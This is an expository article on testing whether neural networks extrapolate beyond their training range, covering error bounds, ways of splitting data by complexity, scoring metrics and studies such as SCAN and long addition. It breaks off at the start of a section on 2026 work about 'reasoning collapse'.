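# Testing whether neural networks extrapolate beyond their training range

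## What it means to test a network beyond its training range

An extrapolation test measures how well a neural network handles cases more complex than any in its training data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training automatically adjusts these weights until the program's answers match a set of worked examples. The tester chooses a measurable property of the cases, such as sentence length or the number of steps in a calculation, trains the network only on cases up to a certain level, and then scores it on cases above that level.

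Addition is a common task for this kind of test because a short program can produce any number of sums with their correct answers. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) used T5, a family of language models that had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. They trained three sizes of T5 to add numbers of up to 15 digits, then tested them on 20-digit numbers. All three, the largest with 3 billion weights, scored zero.

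Later systems have done much better. In *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026), a Transformer (the network design behind most current language models) learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 12 digits, and then got 92.5% of 20-digit problems exactly right. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes models that trained on numbers of at most three digits and could then add 5,000-digit numbers, though only under some training schedules. So a trained model can extrapolate this far, but the ordinary way of testing doesn't show in advance which models will.

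### The ordinary test

Low error on the training sums proves little, since the network may have memorised them. Testers therefore test it on sums from the same source that were held back from training. The training and test sums are assumed to be independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same probability distribution, P.

For the adder, P is the procedure that generates the sums, and its details matter. Nogueira and colleagues used two procedures, which they call balanced and random. The balanced procedure picks a length in digits, with every length equally likely, and then picks two numbers of that length. The random procedure picks each number uniformly from zero to the maximum, so about 90% of the numbers have the full number of digits. "Sums of up to 15 digits" would be a fair description of the output of either procedure.

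Write f for the trained network, x for a sum and y for its correct answer. The expected error of f under P is the probability that f gets a case from P wrong:

error(f, P) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from P.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this quantity the true error. Nobody can observe it directly. What a tester observes is the number of mistakes on a particular sample, and the tester uses that number to put limits on the true error. The same definition works for any other distribution. Let Q be the procedure that makes up pairs of 20-digit numbers:

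error(f, Q) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from Q.

The complexity variable, the property that orders the cases, is the number of digits here. Training includes no cases above the cut-off of 15 digits, and the values that occur in training make up the training range. An in-range test set contains fresh cases from P, and an extrapolation set contains cases above the cut-off. The extrapolation set is one kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which is data from any distribution other than P.

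*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a typical current version of the protocol. It trains models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, then tests them on lengths from 20 to 60 digits in steps of five. The score is exact match, which counts an answer only if every digit is right and the model ends with the end-of-sequence token, the symbol that marks the end of its output.

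### What 10,000 correct sums prove

Suppose the adder faces 10,000 fresh sums from P and makes no mistake. If its true error rate were p, the chance of a clean sheet in m independent cases would be (1 − p)ᵐ, which is never more than e⁻ᵖᵐ. Set that ceiling to 5% and solve for p:

p = ln(1/0.05) / m = 2.996 / 10,000 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

A network with an error rate above 0.03% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test without an error. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the adder's error rate under P is below about 0.03%. Langford proves more generally that if a network makes no errors on m test examples, its error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/m with confidence 1 − δ.

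This formula does not depend on the network's size, the training method or the difficulty of addition. It does assume that the developers chose the network without knowledge of the test cases. It also assumes that the cases are drawn independently from P, which Langford calls the "only unverifiable assumption" of the theory. Ordinary care used to be enough to keep test cases out of training, but Talwar (2026) points out in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that it is much harder to be sure of this separation now that developers train large models on most of the internet.

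The guarantee is also an average over P, so it can hide failures on rare cases even inside the range. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), an early study of a network designed to learn algorithms, reports models that got more than 99% of random sums right at lengths far beyond training but failed on long carries, as in 9,999,999 + 1. In decimal addition, the chance that a carry runs through k digits in a row is roughly 1 in 10ᵏ, and most of the trained models became unreliable when a carry ran through more than six digits. A test of 10,000 random sums will usually contain no carry that long.

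### Two adders that no in-range test can separate

The formula puts a ceiling on error(f, P) and has no term for error(f, Q). Two functions make the gap concrete:

f(a, b) = a + b

g(a, b) = (a mod 10¹⁵) + (b mod 10¹⁵)

Here "mod 10¹⁵" keeps the last 15 digits of a number and discards the rest. This leaves numbers of up to 15 digits unchanged, so f and g give the same answer to every sum in the training range. Both have zero error under P, and no in-range test set can distinguish them, however large it is. Given two 20-digit numbers, g drops the first five digits of each and is wrong every time, so error(f, Q) is 0 and error(g, Q) is 1.

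The function g is plausible, since a machine with 15 slots for digits would compute it. Other functions match f on all sums of up to 15 digits and on any given fraction of longer sums, so the error rate above the cut-off could be anything from 0 to 1. Error within the training range alone therefore puts no limit on error beyond that range.

The construction works outside arithmetic too. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), a paper on evaluating robot controllers, gives a short proof using two controllers that must keep a drifting point near zero. At each step, the point's distance from zero grows by 10% and the controller adds a correction. The trial fails if the point reaches 1 or −1. Both controllers push the point back firmly while it is within 0.5 of zero. Farther out, one keeps pushing and the other does nothing. Trials that start within 0.5 of zero give exactly the same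 results with either controller. When starting points are spread evenly from −0.95 to 0.95, the controller that keeps pushing always succeeds, while the other fails in about 47% of trials.

These functions are constructed examples, but ordinary training produces similar pairs. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), ten runs of the same set-up on addition all reached near-zero training loss, but their performance on longer sums varied widely.

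No network can compute every function, so a function that matches the target within the training range but differs beyond it matters only if the network can compute it. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) prove that if two Transformers with limited precision and no explicit information about position agree on every input up to a certain length, they agree on all inputs. For this class, behaviour on a long enough training range determines behaviour beyond it. But the length that the proof requires can be enormous, because it grows exponentially with features of the network's size, and below a threshold that depends on the task, some competing behaviours can't be distinguished. Drawing conclusions about behaviour beyond the range therefore requires knowledge about the network as well as its in-range score.

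### Why reweighting does not help

Importance weighting is a standard statistical tool for test data that differ from training data. It weights each training case x by Q(x)/P(x), where Q(x) is how common the case is under the test distribution and P(x) is how common it is under the training distribution. If 15-digit sums make up one fourteenth of the training data and half of the test data, each 15-digit training case counts seven times.

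Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted training error equals the error under Q, in expectation, as long as P gives some probability to every case that Q does. If Q includes cases that P does not, the equality fails, and the weighted error is too low for any loss that is always positive. In the adder example, Q never produces any of the training cases, so they all get weight zero, and P never produces the 20-digit sums that should be weighted instead. The weighted error is therefore zero for both f and g. The failure is milder if half the test sums are in the training range and half have 20 digits, but g still has a weighted error of zero when its true error is one half.

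Fang and colleagues fix the method by adding labelled cases from the region that P misses. This works, but it amounts to raising the cut-off.

More general theory has the same gap. A common kind of theorem bounds the error under a new distribution by the error under the old one plus a measure of how much the two differ. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that one quantity in these bounds, which compares the correct labels under the two distributions, can take any value where the training distribution has no weight, and that no sample can determine it. Their replacement mostly compares new cases with nearby old ones, and it assumes that the network's output changes gradually between neighbouring cases. That assumption seems reasonable for many tasks, but less so for exact addition, where going from 999,998 + 1 to 999,999 + 1 changes every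 digit of the answer.

### Extrapolation and other shifts

A change of distribution can do damage without any new lengths. Nogueira and colleagues trained a T5 model on 100,000 sums from their random procedure, with a maximum of 60 digits. It got every test sum from that procedure right and 1.4% of the sums from the balanced one. No test number was longer than 60 digits. But the random procedure yields a number of 30 digits or fewer about once in 10³⁰ draws, so the model had in effect never met a short sum. (Importance weights exist here on paper, and again there are no cases to attach them to.)

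Many shifts that worry practitioners differ even more from the 15-to-20-digit test. A model trained on news stories may have to read contracts, or a camera may start to deliver noisier images. Topics have no order, so no topic lies "above" another. Noise comes in degrees, but it destroys information, and past some level nobody could recover the right answer. The number of digits gives a clear order, and a 20-digit sum has as definite an answer as a 2-digit one. Researchers can also test extrapolation along variables that have little to do with difficulty. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, train networks on visual analogies between small, dim objects and test them on progressively larger and brighter ones, grading each step by its distance from the convex hull of the training data.

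A length test rarely changes only length. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small Transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 92% of them exactly right. When given the same sums with one more leading zero (049+007 in place of 49+07), it got fewer than 0.1% exactly right. It also got close to zero on genuine three-digit sums. A tester who had tried only those might have blamed the larger numbers, even though a change of layout is enough to cause the failure.

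### Why people run these tests

One practical reason to test a network beyond its training range is that developers would like to train on short cases and rely on the result for long ones. Long cases are often rare and can be expensive to label. An expert can check a ten-line proof in minutes but may need months for a hundred-page one.

The other reason is that some tasks follow a rule that is supposed to hold at every size. Column addition needs only 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry, and Shintani notes that the two-digit sums already contain all of them. A person who knows those facts can add numbers of any length. Length generalization is correct performance on inputs or outputs longer than any in training. Henry and colleagues explain that researchers treat it as a sign that a network has learned an algorithm rather than a shortcut tied to length.

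Researchers disagree about how far the sign can be trusted. Some hold that failure above the range shows that the network did not learn the rule. Others attribute such failures to details of the model and the test, of which Shintani's leading zero would be an example. A third view is that the learner's inductive bias, its preference among functions that fit the training data equally well, determines whether training ends at f or at g. The views differ on five questions: whether error inside the range predicts error above it, whether long cases fail because the network lacks the rule or because small errors add up, whether the held-out cases are really new to the network, whether training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and how far beyond the tested levels it is reasonable to project a success.

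## How data are split by complexity

The result of an extrapolation test depends heavily on which cases the tester keeps out of training. The same method can raise accuracy on one split and lower it on another.

### The procedure

For an adder, the procedure might look like this:

1. Choose the complexity variable, here the number of digits.
2. Choose the cut-off, say 15 digits, and remove every longer sum from the training data.
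3. Hold out some sums of up to 15 digits as an in-range test set. This is the control. If the network fails here, it hasn't learned the task even inside its training range, and its failures on longer sums need no special explanation.
4. Sort the extrapolation set into bins by distance from the cut-off, such as 18–20, 21–30 and 31–60 digits, and score each bin separately.
5. Reserve the sums just above the cut-off, with 16 or 17 digits, as a validation set. The tester can use these to choose settings such as the length of training, but they don't count towards the final score.
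6. Choose the metric before looking at any results.
7. Repeat the training with many different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices of a training run, such as starting weights and data order) and score every run.

The choice of validation set changes what the test measures. Suppose a developer trains a network to add numbers using sums of up to 15 digits, tries 50 settings, and keeps the one that does best on 16-digit sums. The network never trained on 16-digit sums, but the developer used them to choose the setting. The final score then shows that some setting extrapolates, but not that a developer without any long sums would have found it. For this reason, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, recommend tuning on a random split when the aim is to measure how a model copes with an unknown test distribution. Here, that means tuning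 on sums of up to 15 digits.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the runs differ, which a tester can't know in advance. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, trained small Transformers on simple English and tested them on phrases in unfamiliar positions. For one training set, 12 runs averaged 55.4% with a standard deviation of 18.2 percentage points. With that spread, the standard error of the average is about 5 points for 12 runs and would be about 10 for three. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, ran each of their networks three times on longer sequences than those in training, and the standard deviation never exceeded 2 points.

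### Choosing the variable

The table gives an example for each common variable. The cut-offs for questions and queries come from Keysers and colleagues, and the number comparison comes from *Neural Status Registers* (Faber and Wattenhofer, 2020). The other rows are illustrations.

| Variable | Task | Training cases | Extrapolation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input length | Turn a question into a database query | Questions of up to 19 grammatical units | Longer questions |
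| Output length | Turn a question into a database query | Queries with up to 7 conditions | Queries with more conditions |
| Nesting depth | Evaluate an expression with brackets | Brackets up to two deep | Deeper brackets |
| Size of numbers | Compare two whole numbers | Numbers from −10 to 9 | Numbers up to the order of 10¹³ |
| Graph size | Find the shortest route through a network of points | 20 points | 100 points |
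| Arithmetic operations | Evaluate an expression | Up to 5 operations | 6 or more |
| Mutations | Predict how well an altered protein works | One or two changes to the protein | Three or more changes |

Some tasks have no obvious property to count, and researchers then sometimes estimate difficulty from how often models answer correctly.

Other tasks have more than one such property. Adding several numbers involves both the length of the numbers and how many there are, as Cho, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2024) note in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*. Each can have its own cut-off, and success on one doesn't imply success on the other. Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, found that their networks could add and subtract larger numbers than they had trained on but failed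 completely at adding more numbers at once than in training.

Nested arithmetic shows how much the choice matters. Take two expressions:

2 + 4 + 1 + 7 + 3 + 5 + 6 + 8

9 − (4 − (3 − 1))

Whether an expression goes into the training set or the extrapolation set can depend on how the tester measures complexity. For example, a sum might have 15 symbols and no brackets, while a subtraction has 11 symbols and brackets nested two deep. If the tester splits by length, with a cut-off of 12 symbols, the sum goes into the extrapolation set and the subtraction can stay in training. If the tester splits by depth, with a cut-off of one, the subtraction goes into the extrapolation set and the sum can stay in training.

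The length split tests whether a network that has trained on nested brackets can keep a running total for longer. The depth split tests whether a network that has trained on long sums can keep track of two unfinished subtractions while it works out 3 − 1, which it never had to do in training. A network could easily succeed at only one of these.

A larger value of the complexity variable doesn't always mean a harder case. In *Pointer Value Retrieval*, Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) built a task in which the first digit of a row points to a position, and the network must combine the digits in a window at that position. The window's size sets the complexity. They measured difficulty by how often small random changes to the input change the correct answer. By this measure, larger windows make the task harder if the answer is the last digit of the window's sum, but easier if it is the window's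 largest or smallest digit. For example, the largest of ten random digits is a 9 about 65% of the time, so a network that always answers 9 would score about 65% on windows of ten but only 10% on windows of one. A tester who used window size as the complexity variable could easily mistake the higher score for extrapolation.

### When a cut-off removes more than size

Long cases often contain things that short cases don't. If a program that generates expressions uses division only in those with more than five operations, a cut-off at five removes every division from training. The network will then fail on longer expressions because it never trained on division, rather than because of their length.

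The COGS dataset pairs English sentences with logical formulas whose variables are numbered by word position in the sentence. Its tests of deeper nesting require variable names that never occur in training. Moisio and colleagues note that this makes the tests practically impossible for networks that must produce the formula symbol by symbol. A score of zero on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a network cannot handle deeper nesting.

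The remedy is to keep the parts of the examples the same in training and testing and change only how they are combined. Keysers and colleagues illustrate this with questions about films. A network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" The training questions contain every part of the test question, but not in that combination.

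They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. In their data, a set of rules generates every question, so the atoms are the individual rules and the compounds are the patterns in which several rules apply together. To compare how often each item occurs in the training set and the test set, they use a quantity called the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖᵅ qₖ¹⁻ᵅ

Here pₖ is item k's share of the training set, qₖ is its share of the test set, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a divergence:

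atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅(atoms in training ‖ atoms in test)

compound divergence = 1 − C₀.₁(compounds in training ‖ compounds in test)

Because α is low for compounds, compound divergence depends more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often it occurs. Suppose 90% of the compounds in the test set are of type X and 10% are of type Y. If the training set has the opposite proportions, the compound divergence is only 0.15. If the training set has no X, it rises to 0.87. With α at 0.5, the divergences would be 0.40 and 0.68.

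To build a split, a program starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to each in turn, always picking the one that brings the two divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes an example to avoid getting stuck. Keysers and colleagues aimed for the highest possible compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. They applied the method to CFQ, their set of 239,357 questions paired with database queries, and used about 96,000 questions for training.

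Splitting CFQ by input length gave an atom divergence of 0.047, more than twice the paper's limit, and a compound divergence of only 0.062. So the length split changed the parts too much and the combinations very little. On the maximum-divergence splits, which had a compound divergence of about 0.70, three kinds of network scored only 15% to 19%, compared with 97% to 99% on a random split of CFQ. Across the splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while the ratio of training length to test length accounted for 11% to 22%.

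The method needs some adaptation for data that were not generated by rules. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) applies it to questions written by people and requires only that every atom occur at least once in training. For video, *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes as the atoms, and keeps the atom divergence below 0.02 and the compound divergence above 0.6.

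Even when the training and test sets contain the same parts, holding out some combinations can create a pattern in the training data that fails on the test set. In a visual version of their task, Zhang and colleagues showed networks a square of four digits, where the top-left digit indicates which of the other three is the answer. During training, the digits 1, 2 and 3 never appeared at the top right, only elsewhere. The other two answer positions had their own missing digits. On test squares that put the missing digits in those positions, two networks that fitted the training data perfectly did worse than chance. They had learned that the answer is never 1, 2 or 3 when the pointer indicates the top right, which was true of every training square.

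High compound divergence doesn't always mean a hard test. In 2026, Moisio and colleagues kept a test set fixed and added new kinds of words and phrases to the training data. This raised compound divergence, and accuracy rose with it (correlations were between 0.89 and 0.96). The additions made the training set less like the test set, but they also gave the network more examples of how new words and phrases behave. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing test sets with the same training data than as a general score for difficulty.

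A divergence split cannot replace a length split either. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) studied pre-training, in which a network first learns from a large amount of general text, in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*. Pre-training helped on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, where their best system reached 42.1% accuracy, but only at lengths that had occurred in training. On a length split of SCAN, a dataset of navigation commands, it lowered accuracy by 8.5% on average. Someone who ran only one of these tests would have been wrong about the effect of pre-training on the other. To test length, one can still borrow from divergence splits by choosing long cases whose words and rules occur about as often as they do in training.

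### The PCFG productivity split

PCFG SET, the dataset of Hupkes and colleagues, consists of instructions for editing strings of letters. For example, "repeat A B C" gives "A B C A B C". Instructions can be nested. Their productivity test splits the data by the number of functions (editing operations such as "repeat") in each sequence. The training set has 81,000 sequences with up to eight functions, and the test set has 11,000 sequences with at least nine.

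This cut-off separates the sets cleanly by number of functions, but not by length or depth:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 1–8 | 9–35 |
| Nesting depth | 1–8 | 4–17 |
| Length in symbols | 3–53 | 14–71 |

A test sequence with nine functions may be shorter and shallower than many training sequences. To draw conclusions about depth, a tester would need to select the cases with a depth greater than eight.

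As a control, Hupkes and colleagues also trained a second set of networks on about the same amount of data, but with long sequences included. Comparing the two sets at the same number of functions separates the effect of the cut-off from the general difficulty of long sequences. The Transformer trained without long sequences scored 0.92 on the ordinary test and 0.50 on the productivity test. It did worse than the Transformer trained with long sequences at every number of functions, so the cut-off caused some of the drop.

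The other two designs were an LSTM, which reads its input one symbol at a time, and a convolutional network, which processes it in short overlapping stretches. They fell from 0.79 to 0.30 and from 0.85 to 0.31. But at any given number of functions, they did about as well as counterparts that had trained on long sequences. So most of their drop probably reflects the difficulty of long sequences, and the headline scores alone would have hidden this. (At equal length or depth, all three designs did worse than their counterparts almost everywhere, but there the held-out cases also tend to contain more functions.)

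Hupkes and colleagues tuned their generator to match the lengths and depths of real English sentences, which makes the data somewhat more natural, although the content is still artificial. Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024) note in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* that most datasets for this kind of test are synthetic and may not capture the variety of real problems.

### The DeepMind Mathematics dataset

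Saxton and colleagues generated two million training questions for each of many types of school mathematics problem, which they call modules. Every module has an in-range test. They limited the probability of generating any particular test question so that at most 2% of test questions could also appear in training.

Fifteen further modules test extrapolation, each in its own direction. Some use larger numbers for addition, multiplication, division or rounding. Others use expressions with more terms, longer lists to sort, larger polynomials to factor, or more letters drawn from a bag in a probability question. This breadth is the dataset's main strength, because a network that extrapolates well in one direction can do badly in another.

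The best network, a Transformer with 30 million weights, averaged 0.76 on the in-range tests and 0.50 on the extrapolation tests. The first average covers every module, while the second covers only the fifteen that have a harder version, so the two would probably differ even if the network extrapolated perfectly. Measuring the effect of leaving the training range therefore requires comparing each extrapolation module with its own in-range counterpart.

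### Grading the distance

Webb and colleagues designed their visual analogies to show whether accuracy falls off gradually or collapses just above the cut-off, which a single extrapolation score can't show. An object's size, brightness, horizontal position and vertical position each have 42 possible levels. They split each scale into six blocks of seven levels to form six regions, and made 19,040 problems for each region. Region 1 has small, dim objects near the top left, and Region 6 has large, bright ones near the bottom right. The networks train on Region 1 and choose each answer from seven objects, so guessing would score about 14%.

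The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over eight networks, for three methods of normalisation. Normalisation rescales the values inside a network to keep them in a common range, and the methods differ in which values they rescale together. Temporal context normalisation, which Webb and colleagues propose, rescales values together across the objects within one problem.

| Normalisation | Region 1 (training) | Region 2 | Region 4 | Region 6 |
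|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal context | 99.1 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 61.6 |
| Layer, recurrent | 100.0 | 52.1 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
| Batch | 99.5 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 30.8 |

The three perform almost equally within the training region. Layer normalisation is well ahead of batch normalisation in Region 2 but behind it by Region 6. The Region 6 gap is a little under two standard errors, so the reversal may be due to chance, but layer normalisation has certainly lost its lead. A test that stopped at Region 2 would have made layer normalisation look like a partial solution.

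Distance from the training range can also be defined in more than one way. Webb and colleagues' first test shifted all the objects along the scales, while their second stretched the differences between objects by a factor of two to six. In the second test, temporal context normalisation scored 77.8% at a factor of two, about the same as in Region 2, but 48.7% at a factor of six.

### Choosing the metric

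Besides exact match, two kinds of score are common. Per-token loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each correct symbol, or token, so lower is better. With a numeric tolerance, any answer close enough to the right one counts as correct.

The three scores can rank the same networks in completely different orders. Imagine three adders tested on sums with 20-digit answers:

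- Adder A gets half of the sums perfectly right. On the other half, it gives every correct digit a probability of only 1%.
- Adder B gets every digit right except the last, where the correct digit has a probability of 1%.
- Adder C gets every digit right except the first, where the correct digit has a probability of 40% and a wrong digit has 60%.

| | Exact match | Loss per digit | Within 1% of the answer |
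|---|---|---|---|
| Adder A | 50% | 2.30 | About 50% |
| Adder B | 0% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Adder C | 0% | 0.05 | 0% |

Adder A is best by exact match, B by tolerance and C by loss. The appropriate score depends on the use. An error in the last digit may not matter in an engineering estimate, but it would in a bank account. Per-token loss can reveal gradual progress while exact match is still at zero, but a model can have a very low loss and still never give a usable answer, as adder C does.

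Numerical errors are hard to compare when the targets differ greatly in size. An error of 5 is large if the right answer is 10 and negligible if it is a trillion, so an average error across bins mostly reflects the largest numbers. Faber and Wattenhofer therefore count the predictions that fall within a narrow interval around the target.

Exact match can be too strict when a question has several equivalent answers. Saxton and colleagues compare answers character by character, which works because each of their questions has one correct answer in a fixed format. Moisio and colleagues use logical formulas that are lists of statements whose order doesn't affect the meaning, so they accept the right statements in any order.

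A tester should also work out what a trivial strategy would score. Faber and Wattenhofer trained a standard network to decide whether two numbers between −10 and 9 are equal. It scored 95% in training and 50% on larger numbers because it always answered "not equal". Only 20 of the 400 possible training pairs are equal, whereas half the test pairs were. The drop in score was therefore not a failure to extrapolate, since the network had never learned the comparison.

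### What a report of an extrapolation test should state

- The complexity variable, exactly how the tester counted it, and its range in each set. The ranges of related properties, such as length and depth, belong here too.
- The cut-off, the number of cases in each set, and how often each level of complexity occurs in training.
- Any words, symbols or rules that occur only above the cut-off, and the atom divergence where the tester can calculate it.
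- The in-range score on the same types of question as the extrapolation score.
- The score of a comparison network that did train on long cases, if there is one.
- The score for each bin, with its distance from the cut-off.
- The data that the developers used to choose settings and to decide when to stop training, and the number of settings they tried.
- The metric, including any tolerance, the treatment of equivalent answers, and whether the network must end its answer correctly.
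- The score for guessing and for always giving the most common answer, in every bin.
- The number of seeds and the score of each run, because an average of 50% could mean that every run got half the cases right or that half the runs got all of them right.
- For a pre-trained network, what is known about long cases in the pre-training data.

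## The view that failure above the range shows the rule was not learned

The procedure for addition is the same for numbers of any length. Suppose a network trained on numbers of up to 15 digits gets every sum right in that range and nearly every sum wrong from 16 digits on. The 15-digit limit comes from the training data and plays no part in addition, so the network must be computing something that depends on that limit. On this view, it has learned a function like g, which agrees with addition only inside the training range.

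On this view, a network that fails above the range may still have learned something useful. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, reviews evidence that networks can cope well with new sentences without systematic rules. In one experiment, a network trained on Wikipedia text had to pick the right verb form in grammatical but meaningless sentences. In Italian it was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 88.4% for people. A rule would offer more, since someone who knows that "super-" turns an adjective into another adjective can in principle understand "super-good", "super-super-good" and so on without limit.

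### Marcus's even numbers

The psychologist Gary Marcus made an influential early case for this view in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He used the identity function, whose output is a copy of its input. The training cases were the 15 even five-digit binary numbers from 00010 to 11110, all of which end in 0. When Marcus informally asked adults what output should go with 11111, they consistently said 11111. But the examples fit equally well with a function that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers, which would give 11110.

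The networks followed the second pattern. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) describes a four-digit version in which a small network trained only on even numbers generally responded to 1111 with 1110.

The failure comes from the training method, backpropagation, which adjusts each weight according to its contribution to the error. This network had a separate input unit and output unit for each digit. The adjustment to a weight leaving an input unit is multiplied by that unit's activity, and the last input unit was always at 0 during training, so its weights never changed. The weights leading into the last output unit are adjusted according to that unit's own errors, and since its correct output was always 0, it learned to output 0. Whatever the network learned about copying the first three digits did not carry over to the fourth.

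Marcus trained another network to test whether the first had failed only because its training included no numbers ending in 1. An extra input set whether the network should copy a number or invert it (turn each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0). Marcus trained the network to invert all 16 four-digit numbers but to copy only the even ones. It still could not copy 1111, although its inversion training had often included numbers ending in 1.

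Marcus's finding concerns what a particular kind of network learns from particular data. Marcus did not claim that networks cannot represent the identity function. The right weights exist, and a network that uses one unit for the whole number, instead of one per digit, generalises freely. Marcus describes the network's answer as "perfectly well licensed by the training data", and objects only that people answer differently.

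Odd numbers are no more complex than even ones, so Marcus's test was not an extrapolation test in the sense used here. It still closely resembles a test on longer sums, because a 20-digit sum uses digit places that 15-digit training never used, and g ignores those places much as Marcus's network ignored the last digit.

### SCAN

Two decades later, the same argument reached the networks then used for machine translation. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created the SCAN dataset, in which a network translates a command into a sequence of actions. For example, the command

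jump opposite left and walk thrice

becomes

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" repeats the action three times. The full dataset has 20,910 commands, built from 13 words and 6 actions.

For the length test, the complexity variable was the number of actions. The training set held all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions, and the test set held the remaining 3,920, which need 24 to 48. One test command is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which needs 16 actions for the first half and 9 for the second. The training set includes each half, but no training command combines them.

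Lake and Baroni tried 180 network configurations, running each five times. The best averaged 20.8% accuracy on the long commands. On a random split of the same dataset, the best network got 99.8% of unseen commands right. For the length split, they did not test unseen commands within the training range, although the best network got at least 95% of the training commands right.

The few successes were close to the training data. The configuration that did best across all the experiments scored 13.8% on the length test, and its accuracy fell sharply between 25 and 26 actions. It succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words, the only lengths that had produced sequences of 20 or more actions in training. It failed on short commands with long answers, such as "jump around left thrice", which needs 24 actions.

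Lake and Baroni also tested whether the networks failed only because they stopped too early, by forcing each network to continue until its answer had the right length. The top network's score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping too early was a large part of its problem. But the other configuration's score rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%, and the top network's score still fell from about 96% on 24-action commands to 23% on 48-action ones.

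Lake and Baroni anticipate the objection that these results only confirm a basic principle of statistics, that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They answer that the training and test sets look very different as strings of actions but quite similar in terms of rules. The actions for "x and y" are the actions for x followed by the actions for y, and the training set contains every modifier and connective that the long commands use. They call the test a "fair task" for a system that translates the commands correctly.

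Their most telling evidence for a missing rule may come from an experiment that had nothing to do with length. A network saw "turn left" only on its own in training, then had to use it in longer commands. It did well, with about 90% correct. But in a typical run, it got "jump right and turn left twice" right and "jump right and turn left" wrong. A learner that understood "and" and "turn left" would hardly fail on the simpler command. (Other researchers soon questioned the dataset: *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization, and *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) introduces new splits.)

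### gSCAN and long addition

In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) supplied the in-range test that SCAN's length split lacked. Their dataset, gSCAN, pairs each command with a grid of coloured shapes, so the right actions for "walk to the red circle" depend on where the circle is. They trained a network on cases that need up to 15 actions and tested it on cases that need up to 47. Every instruction in the test also appeared in training, but with layouts that needed fewer actions.

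| Actions needed | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 (unseen cases) | 94.98% |
| 16 | 19.32% |
| 17 | 1.71% |
| 18 or more | Below 1% |
| All cases above 15 | 2.10% |

The first figure averages over all lengths up to 15, so accuracy at exactly 15 may have been lower. Even so, one or two extra actions can hardly make the task itself so much harder.

Nogueira and colleagues draw the same kind of conclusion from arithmetic. Besides the zero scores on 20-digit sums, they found that more data did not help beyond a certain point. A model with 770 million weights, trained on up to 30 digits, got between 20% and 50% of 60-digit sums right, whether it had 100,000 training examples or 10 million. They concluded that the models did not seem able to learn addition rules that are independent of length.

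One result from the same experiments fits this conclusion less well. When the training range went up to 50 digits, the largest model got 98.8% of 60-digit additions right. A version of g that keeps 60 digits would pass this test too, but the result means that the failure at 20 digits was not a fixed limit of the model.

These results all come from earlier networks. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that some Transformers trained on 5-digit sums can add longer numbers if they encode the relative positions of digits. Some of the 2026 models described earlier extrapolate from three digits to thousands of digits. These successes refute the general claim that networks cannot learn a procedure that works at every length, but they don't show that the inference was wrong for the networks that failed.

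### "Reasoning collapse" in 2026

Researchers still use this inference with much larger models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. Its design builds on Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Each puzzle has at least five levels of difficulty, and the instructions change only in the details of the puzzle.

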